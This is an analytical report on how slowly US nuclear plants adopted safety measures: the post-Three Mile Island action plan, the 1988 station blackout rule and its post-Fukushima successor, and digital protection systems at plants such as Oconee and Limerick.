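In November 1980 the NRC issued a narrower document, *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, which set out what it required of plants. The agency made many of these requirements binding through orders to individual plants. Staff later ranked most of the remaining items by how much risk each would remove for its cost, and dropped those that ranked lowest. Any further requirements for existing plants also had to pass the backfit test.

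### The 1985 audit

In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the progress the NRC and the utilities had made on the plan six years after the accident.

Progress on the two kinds of work is hard to compare because many of the items the NRC listed for its own staff were studies or revisions of guidance, such as a short-term study of training simulators. It is usually harder to tell when work like this is finished than when a hiring requirement has been met.

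Any count that relies on utilities' reports may also include tasks that were finished but done badly, because a utility has little reason to report its own poor work.

GAO recommended that the NRC's chairman send Congress a one-time account of all 176 items. The NRC delivered it on 23 January 1987, 18 months after the audit, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Congress therefore waited nearly eight years after the accident for an item-by-item account. The account gave the status of the items but set no new deadlines for the utilities or the NRC staff.

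### Fast and slow items

The items differ so much in speed that an average would describe hardly any of them.

| Measure | Counted to | Time since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| First NRC bulletin to plants | Sent, 1 April 1979 | 4 days |
| Technical adviser on each shift; direct signal of relief-valve position | Deadline, January 1980 | 9 months |
| All the short-term recommendations | Deadline, January 1981 | 21 months |
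| 99% of applicable requirements, all plants together | Reached by December 1990 | Under 12 years |
| All requirements at 82 plants | Reached by December 1993 | Under 15 years |
| Control-room corrections at the slowest plants listed in 1990 | Forecast, December 1995 | Nearly 17 years |

The deadlines show when the NRC wanted the work done, so they are lower bounds for any plant that was late.

Staffing changes were among the fastest parts of the plan to carry out. The NRC wanted every plant to have someone with engineering training on each shift to advise the supervisor in an emergency. The requirement did not depend on a plant's layout, so the agency could set the same rule and deadline for all of them. Utilities could also put people on duty first and complete their training over the following year.

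Improving the operators' training was harder. By the end of 1982, delays had outweighed the early progress, according to GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982). GAO wanted the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after the accident, to agree on how to coordinate their training work. As with the airlines, a measure that needed no hardware could still take years when people had to decide what to teach and who would check it.

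Control-room redesign was the slowest large item. Engineers and operators at each plant had to examine the panels, identify displays and controls that would mislead someone in an emergency, report the problems to the NRC and design corrections. Control rooms differed, so a solution at one plant might not suit another. Utilities had to install many of the changes while the reactor was shut down. Plants shut down to refuel only every year or 18 months, so missing one outage could delay the work until the next.

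Hardware explains only part of the difference. The direct signal of valve position was also hardware, but it was a small addition that met the same need at every plant, and the NRC set a deadline of nine months after the accident. The control-room work took much longer because each utility had to find out what was wrong before anyone could specify a fix. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a measure is the same everywhere, as well as whether it requires hardware.

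In January 1983 the NRC supplemented its November 1980 document, letting each utility propose its own dates for work on control rooms and emergency displays. This was realistic, since a single deadline would probably have forced some plants into hurried changes that operators then had to relearn. But it also left Congress and the public without a common date for judging whether a plant was late.

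### The count in the early 1990s

James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the commissioners regular progress papers. His *Implementation of the TMI Action Plan* (December 1990) reported that plants had implemented 13,683 of 13,863 applicable requirements. Of the 180 still open, 64 concerned control-room reviews and 47 concerned the safety parameter display, a console that shows operators the most important measurements in one place.

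Control-room work went more slowly than the overall figure of 99 percent suggests. The list of open requirements has one entry per plant for control-room corrections, and 64 of these were still open, so at most 50 of the 114 plants (44 percent) had finished the corrections. Those at Haddam Neck and Millstone 1, both in Connecticut, were not expected to be finished until the end of 1995.

The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had 49 of the 180 open requirements. The Tennessee Valley Authority had shut down its three reactors in 1985 and was still preparing to restart them. Taylor attributed many of the slipped dates at US plants to Browns Ferry and to refuelling outages that utilities had rescheduled. The open requirements at Browns Ferry posed less danger to the public than their number suggests, because a reactor that has been idle for years produces far less heat than one that has just stopped.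 But if the lag is measured until every licensed reactor had met every requirement, it could be as long as 28 years, because Unit 1 did not run again until 2007.

Taylor said that all the changed dates still fell within the timeframe in the June 1989 report. Plants expected to complete about 57 percent of the 180 requirements by the end of 1991, leaving about 77. The acting chairman of the NRC, Rogers (1993), wrote that the number of open requirements had fallen from 86 to 61 since the previous annual report. If the previous report came out about a year earlier, plants still had more open requirements in late 1992 than they had expected to have at the end of 1991. Requirements that the NRC reopened may explain some of the difference, but the gap suggests that the utilities' forecasts were optimistic even for the last 1 percent.

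By December 1993, nearly 15 years after the accident, 82 of 109 plants (75 percent) had met every requirement. Of the 61 requirements still open, 34 were at Browns Ferry 1 and 3, and the other 27 were spread over 25 plants. The industry had met more than 95 percent of the requirements by the end of 1990, passing the mark that ends the turnover stage, but the share of plants that had met all of them was still well below 95 percent three years later. The share of finished plants shows when the industry had absorbed all the lessons, while the share of requirements met is closer to the average plant's progress.

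### How the counts can mislead

The 1990 figure of 99 percent is a share of Taylor's 19,608 possible requirements, not of the plan's own items. That total is exactly 172 for each of the 114 plants, which is close to the plan's 176 items only by coincidence. The 172 include separate entries for describing, installing and fully implementing a single display console, and they leave out work that only the NRC had to do.

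A total can also change when items are regrouped or split, even if no one has done any work on them. Within months of publishing the plan, NRC staff combined the 17 actions for the commissioners into seven subject areas. The NRC's historical table of what became of each item splits the plan's first chapter, which covers operators, procedures, control rooms and quality assurance, into 98 entries.

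| Final status of the first chapter's entries | Number |
|---|---|
| NRC required plants to carry it out under the November 1980 document | 21 |
| Led to a rule, new review guidance or something equivalent | 13 |
| Resolved without any such result | 26 |
| Licensing issue, mostly about the NRC's own inspections, data and studies | 27 |
| Dropped | 8 |
| Covered by another item | 3 |
| Total | 98 |

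If all of these count as closed, the chapter is 100 percent complete, but only 34 entries, about a third, led to a requirement or a changed regulatory document. That share understates adoption, because practice can change without a rule, as it did with automatic braking. The entry on accrediting training institutions, for example, ended without a regulatory product, yet by 1989 the industry was accrediting operator training programmes nationally while the NRC monitored the process.

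Dropped items can make the measured delay look too short, because they never add a long delay to the data. Seven of the eight dropped entries came from a group of 11 on quality assurance. Some may have been poor ideas, but the table does not give the reasons they were dropped. It is better to report dropped items separately than to delete them or count them as finished.

Items that the NRC merged into other work are harder to follow. For example, it transferred three items on removing heat from a shut-down reactor to a separately tracked safety issue, A-45, so the plan gives no end date for them.

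New plants also raise the percentage. Taylor's total grew after June 1989 partly because the NRC had added two newly licensed reactors to the count, Limerick 2 and Comanche Peak 1. The NRC could require most of the improvements before licensing a reactor, so each new reactor added many completed requirements even if older plants made no progress.

The most serious problem is that a finished task may not have been finished well. In March 1989, the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) summarised a decade of work. It reported that control-room instruments and layouts had been reviewed, that plants had been "modified as necessary" and that operators had their new safety displays. Yet 21 months later, 64 plants still had control-room corrections to finish. Both statements can be true if the reviews were mostly complete and the corrections were not, but the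 1989 summary did not make that clear.

Taylor's list gives new completion dates for the display consoles at 15 or more plants, including Davis-Besse, but has no dates for them in its May 1989 column. The most likely explanation is that the NRC had counted these consoles as finished and then reopened them. If so, an analyst who relied on the earlier status would have dated adoption at least a year too early. The NRC's later annual reports, starting with *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Power Plants*, recorded separately whether a plant had implemented a requirement and whether the NRC had verified it. The later of those two dates is the safer endpoint for measuring how long adoption took.

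## Station blackout, a risk identified before the accident

Unlike the Three Mile Island plan, the NRC's rule on station blackout dealt with an accident that had not yet happened. A station blackout is the loss of both off-site and on-site alternating-current (AC) power at a nuclear plant. Researchers described the risk in 1975, and the NRC issued the rule just under 13 years later, in June 1988. No blackout melted a reactor core until March 2011, at Fukushima in Japan. American plants got equipment meant for a blackout as long as Fukushima's about 41 years after researchers described the risk.

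### Why a reactor needs alternating current

When a reactor shuts down, its chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing heat. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown. A day later it produces about 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. Most of the pumps that remove this heat have AC motors. The plant's own generator has stopped, so their power must come from the grid or, if the grid fails, from emergency diesel generators on the site.

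Plants can cool the core for a while without AC. Steam made by the reactor's heat drives a turbine that powers a water pump, and batteries supply direct current (DC) for instruments and controls. NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), the guide that accompanied the rule, explains that the outcome depends on how long these systems last and how soon operators restore AC.

During a station blackout, the batteries can run down, although operators can make them last longer by switching off nonessential equipment. The tank that feeds the pumps can also run dry, and the compressed air that moves some valves can run out. Rooms without ventilation may become too hot for the equipment in them. In pressurized-water reactors, the most common American type, the seals on the main coolant pumps also lose their cooling and may leak.

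### From a risk estimate to a rule

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first full attempt to calculate how often reactors would have severe accidents. It broke each accident into a chain of failures and combined their probabilities. According to the NRC's *Item A-44*, the study found that a station blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of the two plants it examined in detail, although it judged that total to be small.

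Plant records added to the concern. Diesel generators had often failed to start or run in tests. Several plants had lost all grid power, and a few had briefly lost both grid and diesel power. The NRC dates its listing of blackout as an unresolved safety issue to its 1979 annual report, but its later review of the rule gives 1980, when it issued a detailed plan of work. The listing came four or five years after the study.

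NRC contractors published four technical reports between 1983 and 1985. The final rule (Federal Register, 1988) summarises their results. A site lost all off-site power about once in ten years. Half of these losses ended within about half an hour and 90 percent within about three hours. A diesel generator failed about once in 40 attempts in the late 1970s and once in 50 in the early 1980s.

If two diesels each failed once in 40 attempts, independently of each other, both would fail about once in 1,600 attempts. The contractors' figure for a plant that had two diesels and needed one was about once in 500, presumably because a shared fault or maintenance can disable both. If each such plant lost grid power once every ten years, it would have a blackout about once in 5,000 years, and 100 such plants would together have one about every 50 years. Most of these blackouts would end before the fuel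 was damaged.

The NRC proposed a rule in March 1986 and issued it on 21 June 1988. The rule required every plant to be able to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length, and to have procedures and training for one. The guide set that length at 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours, depending on the number and reliability of the diesels, how often the site was likely to lose the grid and how long the grid would probably take to restore. In one worked example, a plant that needed one of its two diesels had to last four hours if each diesel failed no more than once in 40 attempts, and eight hours if they failed up to twice as often. A plant could also rely on an additional AC source, such as a gas turbine, if it was sufficiently independent of the plant's other AC sources.

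### The cost-benefit case and the objections

*Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (1988), by Rubin of the NRC staff, contains the calculation behind the rule. It estimates that blackouts would damage the core of an average reactor 4.2 times in 100,000 years of operation before the rule and 1.6 times after it. For 100 reactors, that is one accident in about 240 years before the rule and one in about 625 years after. At the worst plants, the figure before the rule was 30 times in 100,000 years.

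He converted the improvement into radiation dose, measured in person-rems. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. An average blackout accident would expose the population within 50 miles to about 2 million person-rems. Multiplying that by the reduction of 2.6 in 100,000, 25 remaining years of operation and 100 reactors gives about 130,000 person-rems. Rubin calculated the total plant by plant and got about 145,000.

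He expected plants to spend $60 million, an average of $600,000 per reactor. His estimates ranged from $350,000 for a plant that needed only an assessment, procedures and training to about $4 million for one that needed substantial modifications. With the NRC's own costs included, preventing a person-rem of radiation exposure would cost about $425, below the $1,000 that the agency was prepared to pay. Subtracting the clean-up and replacement power costs that utilities would avoid lowered the figure further.

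Rubin also considered stricter requirements. Requiring four hours at every plant would have left some with too much risk, and requiring eight would have cost some plants more than it was worth. An extra diesel or another cooling system that needed no AC power would have cost $10 million to $30 million per plant.

The industry opposed the rule. Of 53 letters on the proposal, 45 came from the industry, and 39 of those supported a submission from its joint body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC). NUMARC argued that utilities could resolve the issue themselves. They would review their sites, reduce the risk at any that fell into the eight-hour group, write blackout procedures, stop testing diesel generators with sudden cold starts, which wore them out, and track how often emergency power was unavailable. NUMARC said that the staff had underestimated the cost of the rule, overestimated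 how much radiation it would avert and paid too little attention to differences between plants. It also objected to any demand that the new equipment meet the NRC's strictest quality standard, saying that this could become "a documentation exercise".

The NRC had given the industry a good argument by stating that blackouts posed no undue risk with or without the rule. Its case therefore depended on the cost-benefit analysis, and the rule also had to pass the backfit test. The industry's cost objection was partly right. After the industry criticised the early estimates, the NRC raised most items by 20 to 140 percent, and the final figures include that correction. The claim that voluntary action would be enough was weaker. Rubin assumed that the industry's programme would deal with the eight-hour plants and calculated that applying the rule to the rest would still cost only about $700 per person-rem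 prevented. His comparison was rough because he had few details of the programme, which did not require any plant to show how long it could withstand a blackout.

NUMARC then wrote a manual for meeting the rule, and in 1988 the NRC accepted it as an alternative to most of its own guide.

Other commenters wanted a stricter rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the NRC should not weigh costs, because plants needed these improvements to comply with existing requirements for reliable power. The Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety wanted the NRC to give plants no credit for equipment that had not been built and tested for safety use. The NRC replied that the improvements went beyond what adequate safety required, so it could consider their cost. It also decided that the new equipment did not have to withstand earthquakes, because earthquakes had not been a major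 cause of lost off-site power.

### What the NRC found when it checked

The rule had no single compliance date, and the NRC assessed each plant's plans separately. By October 1994 it had finished pilot inspections at eight sites. It found only minor weaknesses and decided that further team inspections were unnecessary. It is therefore reasonable to say that the compliance stage ended in roughly the mid-1990s.

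The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, published in 2003 from a manuscript completed in 2000, compares what the agency expected with what happened.

| Measure | Expected in 1988 | Found by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage from blackouts, per 100,000 reactor-years | 1.6, down from 4.2 | 1.0, down from 4.2 |
| Coping time | 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours | 4 or 8 hours at all 108 plants |
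| Plants that modified equipment | 39 | 72 |
| Extra power supplies | None | 19 |
| Total cost, including the NRC's | $61.5 million | $237 million |
| Cost at a single plant | $350,000 to $4 million | $350,000 to $20 million |

The average cost was about $2.2 million per plant, almost four times the forecast. Without the extra power supplies, it would have been about $600,000, as Rubin had predicted. Some utilities had bought the expensive option that he had rejected as a general requirement. They had commercial reasons as well, because a plant with a spare diesel could repair the others without shutting down the reactor. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had come close to the Three Mile Island accident in 1977, expected its extra diesel, which cost $9 million, to save $5.25 million over the rest of its life.

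The NRC subtracted $50 million for savings of this kind and concluded that the cost was reasonable. By its own figures, preventing a person-rem cost about $1,050, slightly more than the $1,000 used to justify the rule. In 1997 the staff had used another method and got an average of $4,750. A few very expensive plants raised that average, and the cost was below $1,000 at about 70 percent of reactors.

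The fall in risk is less certain than it looks in the table, because both numbers come from models. The NRC calculated the earlier figure by assuming that every plant could last only two hours, while the later one comes from the utilities' own risk assessments, so part of the difference may be due to the change of method. The review also found eight plants whose assessments may have understated, by factors of 2 to 39, how often they lost off-site power.

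Records from emergency diesel generators are firmer evidence because they count actual starts and failures. Before the station blackout rule, the diesels at 11 of 78 plants surveyed had an average reliability below 95 percent, compared with only 3 of 102 afterwards. But a plant could shorten the blackout it had to be able to withstand, and avoid modifications, by promising 97.5 percent reliability. Of the 44 operating plants that had committed to that level, only 8 achieved it once the NRC counted the time diesels were out of service for maintenance while the reactor was running.

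Hurricane Andrew tested the rule at Turkey Point in Florida in August 1992. The plant's two reactors had originally shared two emergency diesels, and the owner had added two more because of the rule. The storm disabled five other generators on the site. About three and a half days later, one of the original diesels stopped for two and a half hours. Without the new pair, the other original diesel would have had to carry 19 percent more than its rated load and would most likely have failed. A blackout of two and a half hours would have been within the shortest coping time any plant had chosen, so the new diesels probably prevented a dangerous situation rather than a meltdown.

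The NRC also found that weather could interrupt off-site power for longer than the coping times. Restoring power could take up to four and a half days after a hurricane, and it took 28 hours after a tornado in 1998. The plants most exposed to extreme winds had extra power supplies for this reason, but some of these depended on the systems they were supposed to replace. One battery charger, for example, ran on ordinary site power. The review still concluded that no further general requirement was necessary.

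### Fukushima and the American response

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off-site power to the six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesels started at all six. About 40 minutes later the first large tsunami wave flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power, and Units 1 and 2 soon lost their batteries too. According to the NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013), operators lost the ability to cool Unit 1 after several hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 70. The fuel in all three melted. Workers needed more than a week to reconnect the site to the grid.

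The accident did not directly test the American rule, which did not apply in Japan, but it contradicted three of the NRC's assumptions behind the rule: that AC power would return within hours, that a blackout would affect only one reactor at a site, and that earthquakes were a minor cause. Four or eight hours of coping time would not have saved any of the three reactors, but an independent power source might have. Unit 6 still had one working air-cooled diesel generator, which operators also used to supply Unit 5, and the fuel did not melt in either reactor.

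In July 2011, an NRC task force proposed that every plant be able to last at least 8 hours on its own and 72 hours with additional equipment and procedures, with off-site help arranged in advance. The commission's order of 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the earthquake, went further. Plants had to assume that AC power would not come back and that every reactor on the site was in trouble at once. They had to protect the cores, the containment buildings and the pools of spent fuel, first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment kept on the site, and then with equipment brought from elsewhere.

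The industry called its approach FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies", and the NRC endorsed its guidance. Plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, and the industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that could send more to any plant within 24 hours. Plants already had similar equipment because the NRC had made them plan for large fires and explosions after the attacks of September 2001, but that equipment was not required to survive a flood or earthquake or to serve several reactors at once.

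The order required plants to finish no later than the end of 2016. Most did, but the NRC gave some boiling-water reactors longer because part of their strategy relied on new containment vents. The section on turnover covers the separate dispute over filters for those vents.

Writing the requirement into a general rule took longer. In October 2011 the commissioners wanted it done within 24 to 30 months. In March 2013 they agreed to merge it with related work and wait for lessons from the order. They approved the final rule in January 2019 by three votes to two and published it that August. The majority removed a proposed requirement that plants protect the equipment against updated estimates of flood and earthquake hazards, preferring to handle those hazards plant by plant. Since the equipment was mostly in place, the rule mainly made permanent what the order had already achieved.

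| End point | Date | Time since the Reactor Safety Study (October 1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as an unresolved safety issue | 1979 or 1980 | 4 to 5 years |
| Proposed rule | March 1986 | 10 years |
| Final blackout rule | June 1988 | 13 years |
| Plant changes largely complete | About 1994 | 19 years |
| Order after Fukushima | March 2012 | 36 years |
| Deadline for portable equipment | December 2016 | 41 years |
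| Final rule on long blackouts | August 2019 | 44 years |

The stages are hard to separate because plants had some ability to cope with a blackout before anyone had studied that ability properly. If the research stage ended with the 1983 reports, it lasted 8 years. The NRC asked plants for blackout procedures and training in February 1981, before that stage ended, so the entry stage is about minus 2 years. The rule stage then lasted 7 years and the compliance stage about 6, for a total of 19. There was no turnover stage because the rule applied to plants already in operation.

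### Foresight or too little

The NRC issued the 1988 rule on the basis of calculated risk, before a blackout had harmed anyone. The resulting changes made diesel generators more reliable, and the extra power supplies at Turkey Point were in service by 1992, when a hurricane made them necessary.

The fact that no American reactor has melted down in a blackout is much weaker evidence. At the frequency estimated before the rule, 100 reactors had only about a 10 percent chance of such an accident between 1988 and 2011, so there would probably have been none even if the NRC had done nothing.

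The case that the NRC adopted too little rests on how it chose the coping times. It relied mainly on past power losses, most of them short, and treated a blackout largely as a coincidence of separate failures in the grid and the diesels. At Fukushima, the earthquake and the tsunami it caused disabled both. The NRC staff knew that shared failures like this mattered. Rubin reported that a common fault in the diesels could significantly raise the estimated frequency of core damage, but he assumed that plants following existing standards had made such faults as unlikely as was practical. Hurricane Andrew later gave the agency a reason to reconsider the coping times, but its 2003 review did not.

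On its own 1988 estimates, however, the NRC could hardly have justified requiring more. Equipment that eliminated every blackout accident remaining after the rule would have averted an average of 800 person-rems per plant, assuming 1.6 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years, 25 years of operation and 2 million person-rems per accident. That was worth $800,000 at the agency's rate, while the cheapest major addition cost $10 million. The addition would have passed the test only if the actual risk had been more than ten times the estimate.

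The main failure was therefore in the risk estimate, which led to a weak requirement when the cost test was applied. An error that large was possible because the plants' operating records contained almost no information about rare floods and earthquakes. In 2012 the commission declared the portable equipment necessary for adequate protection of the public, without trying to recalculate the benefit. On that legal ground, it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost.

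## Digital control systems and the cost of regulatory approval

The NRC had to order plants to prepare for a blackout, but no rule requires digital protection systems, and an owner who wants one usually needs the NRC's permission first. France has run reactors with digital protection since 1984. In the United States, the first operating reactor to replace its whole analogue protection system with a digital one did so in 2011, and few have followed.

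### How to tell that approval caused a lag

The time between an application and a decision is easy to measure, but it can understate the effect of an approval process, because some owners who expect the review to go badly never apply. It can also overstate the effect, because an applicant still designing or testing the equipment during the review could not yet have installed it.

Comparisons are better evidence of whether the need for approval delays adoption. If it does, firms should adopt digital controls sooner in the parts of their plants where they don't need permission. Plants in countries whose regulators ask for less should adopt them earlier than plants of the same age elsewhere. Applications should increase after a regulator simplifies its process. Firms should also install the equipment soon after getting approval, and if they don't, they had another reason for waiting.

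### Protection systems and common-cause failure

A reactor's instrumentation and control equipment measures conditions in the plant and acts on them. Control systems run all the time and keep the plant steady. Protection systems act only when a measurement such as pressure or water level crosses a limit, and then they shut the reactor down, start the emergency cooling pumps or close valves. A plant typically has four separate channels for each important measurement and acts when two of them show that the limit has been crossed, so one broken channel can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

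In an analogue system, the sensor produces a current that varies with the measurement, and a circuit built for that one function compares the current with the limit. The circuits drift, so technicians have to recalibrate them. A digital system turns the signal into numbers that software compares with the limit. One processor can handle many functions and check itself continuously. At its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, Constellation plans to replace the separate analogue controls for reactor shutdown, steam-line isolation and emergency cooling with a single digital system.

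Four channels protect the plant only if they fail independently. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and any two working channels are enough. Three or more would then fail together about four times in a billion demands. If 1 percent of the failures disable all four channels at once, the system fails about ten times in a million demands, or 2,500 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Software makes it harder to rule out because every channel may run the same program, so a mistake in it would be in all of them from the first day.

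In November 1994, staff at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida found a fault in the computerised sequencers that start its emergency equipment in the right order. A sequencer could fail to respond to a genuine emergency signal during parts of its automatic self-test. All the sequencers had the same flaw, and the tests before installation had missed it. In 1992, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, an operator mistyped a command that happened to be valid on another data link. The computer waited for more input and stopped updating the control room's warning panels, and nobody noticed for 90 minutes.

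### The American record

The United States was early to use computers in reactor protection. Arkansas Nuclear One's second reactor began operating in 1978 with digital calculators that could shut it down. In the early 1990s several plants replaced part of their analogue protection equipment with Eagle-21, a digital system from Westinghouse.

The commissioners set their policy on common-cause failure in July 1993, in a decision about new reactor designs that the staff also applied to operating plants. The policy, quoted in NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, required an applicant to analyse each postulated failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or another that would protect the plant. NRC staff later noted that the analysis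 could use best-estimate methods, which are less pessimistic than the usual ones. The policy also called for manual controls in the control room that did not depend on the computers.

In a 1997 review for the NRC, a National Academies committee said the agency should keep treating common software failure as credible. It was more critical of the licensing process, which dealt with plants case by case.

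Duke Energy made the first full conversion at its three-reactor Oconee plant in South Carolina. Duke withdrew its first application, filed in 2005, and applied again in January 2008. The NRC approved the change two years later, and Duke installed the system in one reactor at a time between 2011 and 2013. The table compares the Oconee project with three later applications.

| Plant | Application | Approval | Review | Installation |
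|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | January 2008 | January 2010 | 24 months | 2011 to 2013 |
| Diablo Canyon, California | October 2011 | December 2016 | 62 months | Not carried out |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana (part of the system) | July 2020 | August 2021 | 13 months | 2022 |
| Limerick | September 2022 | January 2026 | 39 months | Planned from spring 2027 |

PG&E, the owner of Diablo Canyon, wanted to replace the plant's Eagle-21 equipment with a newer digital system. Six months before regulators approved the replacement, PG&E announced that it would close the plant, and it did not go ahead with the project.

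The NRC began simplifying the process after its staff drew up an action plan in May 2016, according to Hunton, England and colleagues (2023) in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*. Guidance issued in 2018 clarified when plants could make less important digital changes without asking for approval. New review instructions that December let the NRC approve a system before the plant had finished testing it. Previously, plants had to wait for those tests, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

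In 2022 the NRC staff asked the commissioners to widen the 1993 policy, and the commissioners agreed in May 2023. *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* kept the existing route and added one that lets applicants use risk calculations to decide how much protection against a common fault is necessary. Approval became easier on paper in three ways over about five years.

### Limerick

Limerick was supposed to show that the new process worked. The US Department of Energy supported the project, and a report on its initial scoping came out in November 2020. Constellation sent its analysis of common-cause failure before the main application to try to get an early decision. According to an August 2022 letter to the NRC, it then withdrew the request for a separate approval and asked for comments during the main review.

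The approval letter, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplementary letters from Constellation. One of them replaced the entire application nearly a year after it was filed, because the company had put confidential information in the public version. Constellation was therefore responsible for some of the delay, though the replacement was otherwise the same and the NRC staff did not have to start again.

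The last major dispute was about whether a single design defect could disable both the main protection system and its backup. Limerick's design includes a diverse protection system as the backup, but both systems send their commands through the same type of device, the component interface module. In July 2025, almost three years into the review, NRC's *Options Available to Constellation to Address the Limerick Proposed Plant Protection System* (2025) recorded that Constellation had not justified its claim that such a defect in the module was impossible. Constellation had planned to rely on thorough testing, but had tested the module's logic but not the logic and hardware together.

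The staff set out nine ways to settle the matter, including finishing the tests, adding diversity to the module, using the new risk-based route and keeping hardwired manual controls. Another was to make the backup independent of the module, as at the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia. Constellation sent four more letters, and the NRC approved the design on 2 January 2026. The approval required the company to finish testing the hardware against earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference before restarting Unit 1 with the new system.

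NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating plant with permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, which is accurate because Oconee's earlier conversion was narrower. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* overlooks Oconee when it describes the project as the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating American plant.

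Constellation had planned to install the system in Unit 1 in April 2026, and the NRC staff had said that a decision by early March would be soon enough. The decision came two months before that, but Constellation (2026), the company's account of the spring outage, lists cooling-tower and generator work and does not mention the digital system. *Limerick Request to Adopt Risk-Informed Completion Times for Digital PPS TS* (2026), a Constellation presentation from March, gives spring 2027 as the installation date for Unit 2. Unit 1 is refuelled every 24 months, so installation there will probably have to wait until 2028.

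The company gave no reason for missing the 2026 outage. Unfinished testing seems a more likely cause than the review, which ended in time, but uncertainty about the review's result may have slowed preparations.

Limerick already had permission to use risk calculations to decide how long some equipment could stay out of service. Constellation left the new digital system out of this arrangement to simplify the application and shorten the review. In July 2026 it prepared a second request, *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026), to get the permission back. The length of the first review doesn't include this extra work.

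### Changes that need no approval

Duke is also replacing a smaller digital system at Oconee, which cuts off feedwater to a steam generator after a steam pipe breaks. Duke needed the NRC's approval to install the original in 2002. This time it used a federal rule that lets plants make changes without the NRC's approval if the changes meet eight criteria. Smith (2026) reports in *HIPS Safety I&C Platform* that Duke planned to take two years from buying the equipment to using it, with the first installation due in late 2026.

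Smith works for the supplier and describes himself as an advocate, so his account is probably favourable. The comparison with Limerick is also uneven, because the feedwater system has one limited function and Duke did not have to change the plant's accident analysis. Duke still had to deal with common-cause failure, but it could judge for itself whether it had done enough. The new system uses two kinds of chip, made by different manufacturers, so that a defect in one is less likely to affect both channels.

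The industry wants to extend this route to main protection systems, arguing that a common software failure during a serious accident is not a credible risk. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations, which improves the proposal's chances.

### France, Britain, Japan and South Korea

France's Paluel 1 started in 1984 with a digital protection system, and the 1,300-megawatt reactors that followed it used the same approach. Britain's Sizewell B began operating in 1995, Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in 1996 and South Korea's Ulchin 5 in 2004, all with digital protection. The comparable American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, entered service in 2023 and 2024.

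The apparent American delay of about 20 to 40 years comes from a comparison with foreign systems in new reactors. American utilities finished only two reactors between 1994 and 2022, both begun in the 1970s. A utility that builds a new plant has to buy a protection system anyway, and its engineers can design the cables, cabinets and control room around it. France's older 900-megawatt reactors mostly kept conventional protection, but Japan converted some operating plants, including Ikata 1 and 2 around 2009, shortly before Oconee. The American delay on retrofits alone is therefore much shorter than the delay on new reactors.

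Britain was also strict. Sizewell B has a second protection system that does not use computers, and the British regulator later required a non-computerised backup for the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. Vogtle has a separate backup too. Utilities have used digital protection in new reactors despite strict rules on common-cause failure. Adding a diverse system to a new reactor costs less than adding one to a plant that is already running.

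| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| France's first digital protection system, 1984 | Oconee 1, 2011 | 27 years |
| France's first digital protection system, 1984 | Vogtle 3, 2023 | 39 years |
| NRC policy, 1993 | Oconee 1, 2011 | 18 years |
| Limerick scoping report, November 2020 | Limerick 2, planned for spring 2027 | 6 years |
| Limerick application, September 2022 | Approval, January 2026 | 3 years |

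Nobody has to convert, so there is no rule or compliance stage to date, and the United States is nowhere near 95 percent use.

### Four explanations

The strongest reason for caution is that engineers may be unable to find serious faults. A draft of the NRC's *RIL-1101* (2014), a research letter on digital hazards, argues that engineering mistakes in complex digital systems tend to be pervasive, and that the usual methods of hazard analysis don't work when a fault has no single location. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. At ten minutes each, the tests take about seven months of continuous running, and any change to the software may mean starting again.

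Actual failures have been less alarming than the theory suggests. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, reviewed more than 300 digital events at American plants from 1987 to 2007 and concluded that software was no more of a problem than other sources of common-cause failure. The utilities paid for the work, and a record this small is likely to miss rare faults, but the review gives some support to the industry's complaint that the NRC singled out software.

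The US government's own research programme favours uncertain licensing cost as the explanation. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) says that the regulatory barriers had largely gone, but utilities were still reluctant because they saw a regulatory and financial risk in going first. The four reviews above took between 13 and 62 months, so an owner could not plan around the average. At a plant that refuels every 24 months, missing an outage by a few weeks can delay the work by two years, while the owner keeps paying its engineers and supplier. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour.

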